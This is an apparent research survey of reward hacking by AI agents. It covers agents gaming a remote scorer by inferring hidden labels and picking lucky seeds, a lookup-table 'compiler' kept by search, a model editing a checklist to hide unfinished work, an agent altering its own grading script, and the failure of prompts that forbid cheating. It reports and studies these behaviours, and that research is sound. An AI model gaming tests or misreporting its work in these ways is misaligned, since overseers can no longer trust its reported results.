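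The agents tried to raise the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which measures how far the student gets from the teacher's level towards the level it reaches with correct labels:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student taught by weak model} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student taught with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

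Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed-off place to run code, and shared findings and programs with the others. Each started from a deliberately vague research direction, such as reweighting the training data. Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from the sandboxes, but the agents could send predictions on the test questions to a remote service as often as they liked and get back a PGR each time. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000, the best method had a PGR of 0.97.

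The agents also gamed the evaluation. On a second task, judging solutions to mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and had the student choose it, bypassing the teacher. On a third, judging computer programs, the agents grouped the programs by the language model that had written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. They also ran programs against their own tests instead of having the teacher or student judge them. The researchers had tried to prevent such shortcuts, for example by balancing correct and incorrect programs at each level of difficulty.

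They had also set aside harder or differently sourced test questions to check that the methods generalised. The mathematics and code questions contained the same patterns, so they didn't expose the shortcuts. The agents' main search therefore used only the chat task, which was more resistant to hacking.

The other exploits relied on the scoring service. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in training), kept whichever scored best, and used it to train the next generation. The best-scoring copy owes part of its advantage to luck on the particular test questions, and the next generation can inherit that advantage. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions had in effect turned their test set into a validation set, also called a development set.

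The agents also used the score to work out individual labels. They picked the five predictions they estimated to be least certain and tried both answers to each, changing one prediction at a time. The answer that gave the higher PGR was correct. Learning a label improves the score only if the prediction was wrong, so an agent gains the most from questions on which it is close to guessing.

Limiting submissions barely helped. The exploits disappeared only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same exploits, because an agent can work out five labels from the scores of one starting submission and five changed versions of it. None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and when they patched some of them, the agents found new ones.

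It is unclear how much the exploits affected the 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the set-up, so the figure should exclude the exploits they found. Reading five labels would also make little difference. On a test of 1,000 questions, an agent that would otherwise have guessed those five answers would gain two or three correct answers on average, or about a quarter of a percentage point. Seed selection is harder to rule out because its result looks the same as an honest improvement. The 0.97 is a development score and could therefore be somewhat inflated even with every detected exploit removed.

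Results on other tasks suggest that much of the improvement was real. The researchers applied two of the agents' best chat methods to mathematics and code, adjusting only their settings. The better one reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The second relied on the student's own untrained judgements. It reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, where those judgements were much weaker. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on new datasets. In a later study in August 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to fix alignment failures one at a time.

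The results were worse in production, where the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems to improve its judgement of which chat responses were more helpful. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the way they asked the model for its preferences, which gave too weak a signal to correct the labels, and they think better questioning might work. They also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to depend on features of the models and data used to develop them. Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but according to the full study it was one that had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, not the one that scored 0.97.

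## Why repeated search finds the scorer's mistakes

Anthropic's agents raised their score partly by training many copies of a model and keeping the best. A loop can inflate a score in the same way even if no one intends an exploit, because picking the highest-scoring candidate favours those that the scorer overrates.

### Selecting on quality plus error

A candidate's score is S = Q + E, where Q is its true quality and E is the scorer's error. A proposer writes N candidates and the loop keeps the one with the highest S. An error that is the same for every candidate does no harm, as Wahi points out, because the ranking stays correct. Errors that differ between candidates matter because a candidate can then win through either high quality or a large positive error.

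Suppose Q and E are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_Q² and σ_E². Relative to an average candidate, the winner's expected gains are

$$\text{gain in score} = m_N\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}, \qquad \text{gain in quality} = m_N\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}},$$

where m_N is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for N = 10 and 2.51 for N = 100. When the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is error. Q and E then contribute to the total in exactly the same way, so a high total is on average half one and half the other.

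In an invented example, a proposer writes programs whose true accuracy averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the scorer's error also has a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest-scoring of 10 programs has an expected score of 66.5% and an expected true accuracy of 63.3%. For the highest-scoring of 100, the figures are 70.6% and 65.3%. More search still produces a better program, but the winner's score overstates its accuracy, an effect that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

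Error tends to account for a larger share of apparent gains as a loop matures. Once the easy improvements are gone, candidates differ less in quality, but the scorer stays just as noisy. If the spread in quality in this example shrinks from 3 points to 1, error accounts for 90% of any further apparent gain.

An extreme case comes from *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers. A coding agent searched for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent saw only the prediction error on six models. Over 34 attempts, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh, hidden model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. With only six models to fit, the search found methods that suited those six but did not improve predictions for the seventh.

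Selection error also hurts the performance of agents that do machine-learning engineering. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), agents that made several independent attempts and submitted the one with the best validation score reached the 64th percentile on average. Submitting the attempt with the best test score would have reached the 71st. The 7-point difference somewhat overstates the loss, because the attempt with the best test score probably got that score partly by luck.

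Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) report in *AIRA2* that some of these errors are bugs that inflate a validation score, and others are random splits of the data that happen to suit a weak solution. Their agents never report their own scores, and the system chooses the final solution using data that played no part in the search. With these changes, results kept improving, from the 81.5th percentile at 24 hours to the 83.1st at 72 hours. They conclude that evaluation noise, not memorised data, caused the decline that earlier work called overfitting.

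A single average can also hide the error. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan, 2026), two candidate scientific models had nearly the same global score, but the one ranked first had collapsed in the boreal regions.

### When a rare exploit enters

Now suppose that one program in 500 contains an exploit that raises its score to 95%, although its true accuracy is 40%. The search will select such a program if it generates one, and the chance that at least one of N programs contains the exploit is 1 − 0.998^N.

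| Attempts | Score of the best honest program | Its true accuracy | Chance that the exploit has appeared | Average true accuracy of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.5% | 63.3% | 2% | 62.8% |
| 100 | 70.6% | 65.3% | 18% | 60.7% |
| 500 | 72.9% | 66.4% | 63% | 49.7% |
| 1,000 | 73.8% | 66.9% | 86% | 43.6% |

The winning program's true accuracy peaks at about 63% after some 20 attempts. After 500 attempts, the winner is on average ten points less accurate than a program picked at random, even though its score is higher than ever.

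Exploits overtake honest gains because honest gains slow down as attempts increase, with m_N growing roughly as √(2 ln N). Going from 10 to 100 attempts adds 2.1 points of true accuracy, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds another 1.6. The chance of finding a rare exploit, however, grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts until finding one becomes likely. Real loops also build on their highest-scoring candidates, so a loop that finds an exploit once can pass it on to every later candidate. The one-in-500 rate depends on what the proposer tends to generate.

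If no score is wrong by more than ε, the winner's true quality is within 2ε of the best candidate's, however long the search runs. A program with an exploit worth five points would usually score below the best of 100 programs without exploits, unless it was already good without it.

Exploits that need several changes at once are also less of a threat. Suppose an exploit needs three separate changes, none of which raises the score alone. A loop that keeps only improvements would discard the first change before the others arrived. If each change had an independent one-in-500 chance of appearing in an attempt, all three would appear together about eight times in a billion attempts. A proposer that works out the exploit in advance can make all three changes at once, which removes this protection.

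### From Goodhart's law to measured curves

Goodhart's law goes back to a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a version of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained proxy reward models on its preference labels, and optimised a language model against those proxies.

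*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a gold reward that first rises with the square root of the KL divergence K, then stalls or falls. K measures how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from the original model's. The square root is consistent with best-of-N selection, because picking the best of N outputs produces a KL divergence of at most ln N − (N−1)/N, and m_N grows roughly as √(2 ln N).

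Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimisation a given amount of scoring data can support. In their theoretical model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward, and the proxy learns from M pairwise comparisons. They prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of rewards and p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Optimising beyond K ≈ ln(pM) risks exploiting the proxy's errors with no further gain to expect. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only 38%.

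The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when they tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. As in the 2022 study, the gold model was another AI system, so we can learn little from the fit about the gold model's own errors.

Quality never falls in the normal model above, so the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) goes too far in concluding, as a general rule, that too much training against a flawed scorer will eventually reduce quality while scores rise. Wahi cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) that finds four possible patterns as selection strengthens: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by recovery.

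The pattern depends partly on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when errors are normally distributed. When extreme errors are more common, pushing the score too far can worsen results on the actual goal, in the worst case without limit.

It also depends on which candidates get the errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that independent errors without heavy tails do not cause overoptimisation, and attributes the decline that Gao and colleagues saw to a link between error and quality. In its example, true quality has a standard normal distribution, and the scorer makes errors only on candidates within one standard deviation of average. Those errors have a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre candidates with lucky errors, so the winner's quality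 can't rise much above 1 however long the search continues. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, because the better of the mediocre candidates need less luck.)

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which lighter-tailed errors make true quality fall faster. Exploits in code usually have this kind of link between scoring error and true quality. For example, a program that returns stored answers has a large scoring error because it does none of the work.

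### Kernels and algorithms

Zhao, Srikanth, Wu and Jiang of Weco AI, which builds AI research agents, measured how often real searches improve only the proxy score in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each ran three searches on every task, with 100 steps of editing, testing and selecting per search.

In 43 tasks from KernelBench, the models had to speed up GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. The proxy score measured a kernel's speed in isolation, and the private evaluation measured the speed of full model training with the kernel in it. Another ten tasks came from ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems such as scheduling and packing, where the proxy score was based on a small share of the test cases. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if it improved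 the proxy score but not the private one.

By that count, 73.8% of kernel optimisations and 46.8% of algorithm optimisations were hacks. On the kernels, one measure rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. The abstract describes this measure as the percentage of reward hacking, while the body describes it as the difference between the proxy and real success rates. The body's description is more plausible, because the standard set-up had a hacking rate of 78.5% on kernels after 100 steps. Either way, the growth matches the table above, in which longer searches find more exploits and fewer genuine gains.

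The 73.8% probably includes many kernels that really are faster. If an operation takes 1% of training time, doubling its speed saves half a percent, which timing noise can easily hide. That kernel counts as a hack if training runs no faster. On ALE-Bench, a solution that merely overfits the public cases also counts as a hack. The figures measure how often a proxy gain failed to carry over, whatever the reason.

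The researchers also tried a remedy they call retrospection. At random steps, or whenever the public score improved, the model reviewed its search so far for signs of reward hacking, and any warning went into later prompts.

| When the model reviewed its search | Hacking rate, kernels | Hacking rate, algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
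| 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each public improvement | 59.1% | 64.8% |

On kernels, reviewing 15% of steps helped, but reviewing 10% or 20% did not. There is no obvious reason only 15% would work, so some of the benefit is probably chance. Reviewing each improvement gave the best result on kernels and the worst on algorithms. Retrospection leaves the selection rule unchanged, so a hacked candidate with the top score is still selected unless the model stops producing such candidates.

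### SpecBench and the lookup-table compiler

The same team then built a benchmark with a cleaner split between proxy and goal. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests combine those features in ways that the specification already requires. For a database, a visible test might check sorting rows into groups, and a hidden one might join two tables and then group the result. The score of interest is the gap

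$$\Delta = \text{share of visible tests passed} - \text{share of hidden tests passed}.$$

Every model learned to pass nearly all the visible tests, but hidden test scores varied widely, and weaker models had larger gaps between the two scores. The gap also grew with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, though size predicted it only loosely (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

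In one run, the task was to write a C compiler, and the search program, AIDE, builds on whichever candidate has scored highest. OpenAI's Codex agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later candidate was only a 2,900-line table of outputs, which Codex had obtained by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. AIDE kept the table because it passed 97% of the visible tests, although it passed none of the hidden ones.

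Such deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces could not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count such failures towards the reward hacking gap, though they acknowledge that these aren't deliberate. Under this report's definition, much of this is unfinished work that the visible tests did not detect.

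SpecBench's own comparison supports this reading. Claude Opus 4.6 had built a C compiler under human supervision without seeing SpecBench, and that compiler still had a 14.5-point gap. It handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones, because its original test suite contained only valid programs.

More search did not reliably close the gap, and among the worst cases the gap often widened. The choice of search strategy had no consistent effect. Always keeping the version with the best visible score produced the largest gap with Codex, but did better than AIDE with an open-source agent. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the database's gap from 35 points to 9 but widened the compiler's by 25 points.

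### A lineage in which hacking fell

In September 2026 the Weco team reported a search that ended with less hacking than it began with. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, by Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of a research agent. Over eight days AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

The system has two loops with different scores. In the inner loop, a research agent edits a program and sees a public score. It then submits one solution, which the system grades on private data the agent never sees. In the outer loop, another agent proposes rewrites of the research agent, and the system keeps a rewrite only if the average private grade improves. A research agent that exploits its public score therefore gains nothing in the outer loop unless the exploit also works on the private data.

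The researchers then measured hacking on kernel tasks that had played no part in the selection. The starting agent hacked 55% of the 38 pairs of a kernel and a training task. The rate was 39% after 47 rewrites and 32% for the final agent, accepted at step 85. Weco's human-built agent hacked 39%.

These rates are compatible with the rise from 26.4% to 57.8%. The earlier study followed agents that searched for 100 steps and could select only on the public score. Here each agent got 20 steps, and the comparison is between agents that the outer loop had chosen by a private score. The definition of a hack also differed. Here, a kernel counted as a hack if it was more than 2% faster in isolation and then either lost over half of that speed-up or crashed in training.

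Separating the scores probably helped. About a quarter of the rewrites that the system graded and rejected had a better public score than the agents they would have replaced. A loop that selected on the public score would have ranked them above those agents. But Srikanth and colleagues didn't run such a loop, so the private grade may not be what reduced the hacking.

They also say that their data do not identify which rewrites were responsible. The final agent adds an instruction to every coding prompt, saying that a hidden private test will score the solution and that robust approaches are better. That instruction alone might explain much of the drop. The final agent also has a rule that penalises suspiciously high scores, but in a replay on test runs, the rule never changed which solution the agent chose.

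With only 38 pairs, 55% is 21 pairs and 32% is 12, and the final agent beat the human-built one by three pairs. Two more runs of the system accepted two and four rewrites respectively, but the paper doesn't report their hacking rates.

One accepted change repaired a task's grading script. The script had failed every test case if any one crashed, and the rewritten agent patched it so that only the crashed case failed. The repair was benign, but it shows that the agent could alter how its own work was graded.

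### Weights, selection and prompts

Wahi uses a worked example without a language model to compare training a model's weights, choosing among its outputs and rewriting its prompt. In the example, a model can give five outputs, a to e, and two faulty scorers overrate different ones.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
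| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Scorer A overrates the rare outputs d and e, and scorer B overrates a, the most common output. The starting model's average true reward is 0.3085.

Wahi models changes to the weights by letting the probability of each output shift freely towards high scores, with a penalty on distance from the starting probabilities that weakens as pressure increases. Selection returns the highest-scoring of n outputs. A prompt can only tilt the probabilities in one fixed direction and by a limited amount. Under scorer A, for example, the strongest prompt raises the probability of output e from 0.5% to about 11%.

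| Method | True reward under scorer A | True reward under scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | rises to 0.666, ends at 0.398 | falls from the start |
| Selection | rises to 0.680, falls towards 0.100 | falls from the start |
| Prompt | 0.603 at the strongest setting | 0.042 at the strongest setting |

Under scorer A, selection does best with eight draws. With 100 draws its true reward falls to about 0.29, below the starting model's, and with 1,000 it returns e more than 99% of the time. The limited prompt avoids this collapse because it can't make e common enough. Under scorer B the exploit is the model's most likely output, so even two draws cut the true reward to 0.18, and the prompt's limit doesn't help.

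A method that moves a model further from its starting behaviour therefore isn't always more dangerous. The danger also depends on where the scorer's error lies relative to the outputs the method can reach. Wahi chose the three rules for convenience, and real training and prompts don't follow them exactly. The example can therefore disprove a general ranking of the methods but can't establish one.

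Many systems combine the three methods. A rewritten prompt can make an exploit more common, selection can then pick it out, and training on the selected outputs can build it into the weights. If a prompt change raises an exploit's probability from 0.002 to 0.02 per output, the chance that it appears at least once among 100 outputs rises from 18% to 87%.

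## Why models try exploits nobody asked for

A search that varies programs at random finds exploits only by chance, but a language model can read the feedback, work out how the scorer behaves, and write the next program to suit the scorer. How often a model does this unprompted depends on the feedback it sees, its training, and how hard the task is to do honestly.

### Feedback in the context window

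In a development loop, a model's context window (the text it can draw on as it writes) usually includes earlier attempts and their scores. The model's behaviour can therefore change between attempts while its weights stay the same. Researchers call exploits that arise this way in-context reward hacking.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) describes an early experiment in which a language model repeatedly revised an essay in response to an evaluator's feedback. The evaluator's scores rose while human annotators' scores fell. The severity of the reward hacking varied with model size in counterintuitive ways, and the researchers found no simple rule for it.

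*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether feedback helps a model find exploits it would otherwise almost never try. In one task, a user asks the model to confirm that everything on a checklist is done before an expensive training run. Some items were the model's job, and it has not finished them. The model scores well only if it edits the checklist to hide this. After a low score, it writes down how it could improve and tries again with its earlier attempts still in its context.

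GPT-4o-mini never found this exploit in about 10,000 single attempts. With feedback, it found the exploit in about 2% of 512 runs, or roughly ten runs. Extra tries alone don't explain the difference. If each run had ten attempts, as in a related experiment, the 512 runs included about 5,000 attempts, half as many as the single attempts. More capable models found the exploit in fewer rounds and more often, in up to 97% of runs.

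GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are now old, and the researchers arranged much of the situation. Their system prompt said that the model was in reinforcement learning and gave the location of the training code. An honest report always scored badly. The results show that feedback can lead a model to a rare exploit, but not how often this happens in ordinary loops. Even with feedback, neither model rewrote its own reward function, the most extreme exploit available, unless the researchers also fine-tuned the model.

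In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when some of the feedback is wrong. They swapped the expected outputs of two tests in programming problems. If one test expected 3 and another 7, the first now expected 7 and the second 3. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed. It could change its program but not the tests, and hidden, correct tests measured whether the program still worked.

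All six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less accurate over successive rounds. Claude's accuracy kept falling when the tests were faulty but kept improving when they were correct. For most models, 40% to 70% of the errors were "semantic drifting", in which the model's new program departed from the original specification or solved a different problem. A minority of failures were obvious cheats. Semantic drifting resembles the contract loop in which wrong labels led a proposer to delete the tax rules, because in both cases the model treated a faulty scorer as correct. Adding a line that returns the wrong output a test expects for one particular input is closer to reward hacking, since the program passes that test without solving any problem.

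### Habits from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. If the model tries an exploit during training and it scores well, the model becomes more likely to repeat it, and may keep using it in later work.

Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests models on data processing, log analysis, performance optimisation and reconstructing records from several files. The workspace contains files often found in real evaluations, such as a checking script or metadata, and Thaman planted no other weaknesses. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract identifiers from a large log, which takes about eight steps. It found a file the task hadn't mentioned that already contained the answers, and copied them in two steps. The output was correct, so the run counted as a success as well as an exploit.

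DeepSeek-V3 used exploits 0.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and DeepSeek-R1-Zero used them 13.9% of the time (10.0% to 18.5%). The intervals are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The two models have the same architecture and the same pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text). The tasks and software were also the same.

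The models were still trained differently after pretraining. V3 was trained mainly with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero may exploit more because reinforcement learning taught it to, or because it was not trained on the examples of ordinary helpful behaviour that V3 was. Thaman therefore calls the result an association.

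Thaman also cites as support that the gap appears in all four task families. But each family has ten instances of six steps, so even one exploit would give a rate above 1%, and the published family rates for V3 range from 0.4% to 0.8%. These rates can't be simple counts, so the agreement between families deserves less weight than the overall gap.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. It used eight settings, five of which involved no code. In one setting, a model must summarise several articles, but the file for one of them is empty, and the grading script checks only the format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the script and invented a summary of the missing article.

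In all four pairs, the trained model exploited more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 was 56%, far below the 23-fold gap between V3 and R1-Zero. R1's training also included supervised fine-tuning, which may have reduced its exploiting. The two comparisons used different settings, and a rate that starts high can multiply less before reaching 100%. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, since the untrained models sometimes made too little progress on the harder tasks to have a chance to cheat.

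The increase averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest this is because much of the training used code. Longer reasoning made less difference. All six models they tested exploited more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three. The two Claude models exploited at least as often with no reasoning.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead models to try exploits nobody asked for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the two models with a 0% exploit rate on Thaman's standard tasks, also had reinforcement learning, along with other training for safety and helpfulness.

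### How the habit forms in Countdown-Code

Khalifa and colleagues tracked how often models exploited the test while training on their arithmetic puzzles. Models that had first learned from a set of examples containing 1.2% cheats began reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero. Most of the larger ones learned to exploit the test within 100 training steps, but Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same examples, never did.

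Reinforcement learning strengthened the cheating that a few bad examples had introduced. The strongest evidence is that when Khalifa and colleagues deleted every cheating example and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

Seeing the cheats also seems to have taught the 7B model a particular technique, as it almost always rewrote the test to report a pass. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller model that learned to cheat by reinforcement learning alone, left the test untouched and changed the target number to match a sum it could work out. Some models that had been solving puzzles honestly stopped doing so as they learned to cheat.

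Reward hacking also carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitoring model labelled as hacks rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Here the models copied expected values from the visible tests, so the behavior that carried over was broader than rewriting a test file. The monitor's agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial, so the exact percentages are less certain than the rise.

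Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect with their swapped tests. They counted the rounds in which each model made a hacking error.

| Model | Before training | After training | After training that included wrong tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |

Better programming may explain part of the rise, because a model that writes more correct programs has more of them to break. But Qwen3's accuracy on the unaltered problems rose only from 47.4% to 56.9%, while its errors nearly quadrupled. Hard-coded answers alone rose from 73 to 435. Adding examples with wrong feedback to the training data cut these to 15 but slightly lowered accuracy on a separate benchmark. Training can therefore teach a model either to follow bad feedback or to resist it.

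### When honest work is hard or impossible

Thaman also made harder versions of the benchmark's tasks, with more data, tighter limits and added decoys, while leaving the available exploits unchanged. An honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, for example from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rise for Claude is too small to be significant alone, but it is unlikely that all 13 rates rose by chance.

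When Thaman chained the tasks, the rate jumped at a length of five steps. The fifth step is the first one the grader checks against data the agent can't see. Thaman suggests that models take shortcuts more readily when they can't check their own work. Longer chains also give a model more chances to cheat, but that would more likely produce a steady rise than a jump.

Thaman made exploits harder by protecting the grading files, restricting access to other files, enforcing strict output formats and verifying each step. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely moved, from 83.2% to 82.8%. If the models had depended on the exploits, the success rate would have fallen further, so most of the exploits were shortcuts around work that the models could do.

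ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a set of contradictory coding tasks that have no honest solution. According to Khalifa and colleagues, frontier models cheated up to 76% of the time on its realistic variants. The rate was 0% to 13.9% on Thaman's standard tasks, but the two results are compatible because models could solve Thaman's tasks honestly. Lu and colleagues' runs with a missing access key are closer to ImpossibleBench.

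A model that cannot pass a test honestly can still stop and report the problem. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built a similar test, with one wrong unit test per problem, and gave models a command for quitting without submitting any code. Across their settings, offering a way out or forbidding specific exploits reduced the cheating substantially but did not end it. Some of the cheating on impossible tasks therefore happens because the test gives the model no way to quit.

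### Instructions not to cheat

In June 2025 METR, which evaluates frontier models, reported unusually high rates of reward hacking in RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. METR also tried adding different sentences to a prompt. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints the results.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to stick to the methods that the designer had in mind | 95% |
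| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A claim that the work will help Alzheimer's research, with a request to avoid shortcuts | 70% |

All five figures are multiples of five, which is consistent with 20 runs per prompt. If so, the best results are only two runs better than the original, and the differences could easily be due to chance. None of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour.

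A participant in a one-week project sprint at BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, repeated one of the tasks with o3, the model METR had found especially prone to reward hacking. o3 had to speed up a language model's fine-tuning script while keeping the resulting weights almost identical to a reference copy. The score depended on running time, and the instructions named the scoring script. The obvious exploit is to skip the training and copy the reference weights.

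o3 cheated in all ten runs, according to GPT-5, which acted as judge. One of its reasoning fragments reads "Real training is unnecessary for scoring". The participant then added a sentence saying that the model couldn't copy the reference and had to train its own. This made no difference. A warning that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification cut the count to three runs in ten.

A gap as large as ten against three would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. But the result covers one task and one model, and relies on a single judge that the participant only spot-checked. The participant also calls the fix brittle and doesn't claim to know why it worked.

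### How often it happens now

Rogero, who writes for MIRI, a nonprofit that warns of extreme risks from AI, collects several measurements from 2026. The table lists them alongside two from the benchmarks already described.

| Measurement | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of the MirrorCode tasks | attempts to reward hack, whether or not they worked | about 80% of attempts |
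| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro | fixes that the model looked up instead of working out | 63% of successful fixes |
| Transluce, real coding sessions | severe cases of overstating success or weakening oversight | nearly 2% of transcripts |
| Thaman, 13 models on standard tasks | any exploit that appears in the logs | 0% to 13.9% |
| Lu and colleagues, agents that build agents | runs that an auditing agent flagged | 4.3% of runs |

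The first three figures can't be ranked against each other. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, left failed attempts out of the denominator, and whether looking up a public fix breaks a rule depends on the task. METR counted failed exploits as well as successful ones. Transluce, a research organisation, examined ordinary use, where there may be no scorer to exploit, and its figure covers only the worst cases. None of these figures measures how often exploits occur in development loops in general.

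The sources also disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models, while ImpossibleBench found that they generally do, except among Claude models. SpecBench suggests the opposite, with smaller gaps for stronger models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on its suite of software tasks. Stronger models can probably find more exploits but also need them less.

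### Whether models know that they are cheating

Researchers disagree about whether these models cheat knowingly or just do what their training rewarded. Rogero writes that many of the 2026 cases look deliberate and premeditated. Khalifa and colleagues argue that a loophole and an imperfect reward are enough to cause reward hacking, without any hidden agenda. They distinguish it from scheming, in which a model strategically pursues goals that conflict with its developers' goals.

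The argument that models cheat knowingly relies heavily on what they write before they act. In transcripts from OpenAI's training runs, models proposed to "fudge" a result or make a checking function always return true. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. Some exploits also take planning, as when GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.

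In another experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, fine-tuned o3 on assumptions about what people wanted and what the grading algorithm rewarded, then tested cases where the two conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, and increasingly so as training went on. This suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a model to aim for the grader's approval in general, rather than just a collection of separate tricks.

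The opposing case starts from systems that plainly have no intentions. Rogero cites an image classifier that was supposed to detect pneumonia but learned to recognise scans from hospitals with many pneumonia cases, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts simple grid-based games to language models and concludes that reward hacking is a structural consequence of optimising a proxy with a capable model. These examples show that a system can exploit its score without knowing it, but not that this is what happens when a model writes out a plan to fool a test.

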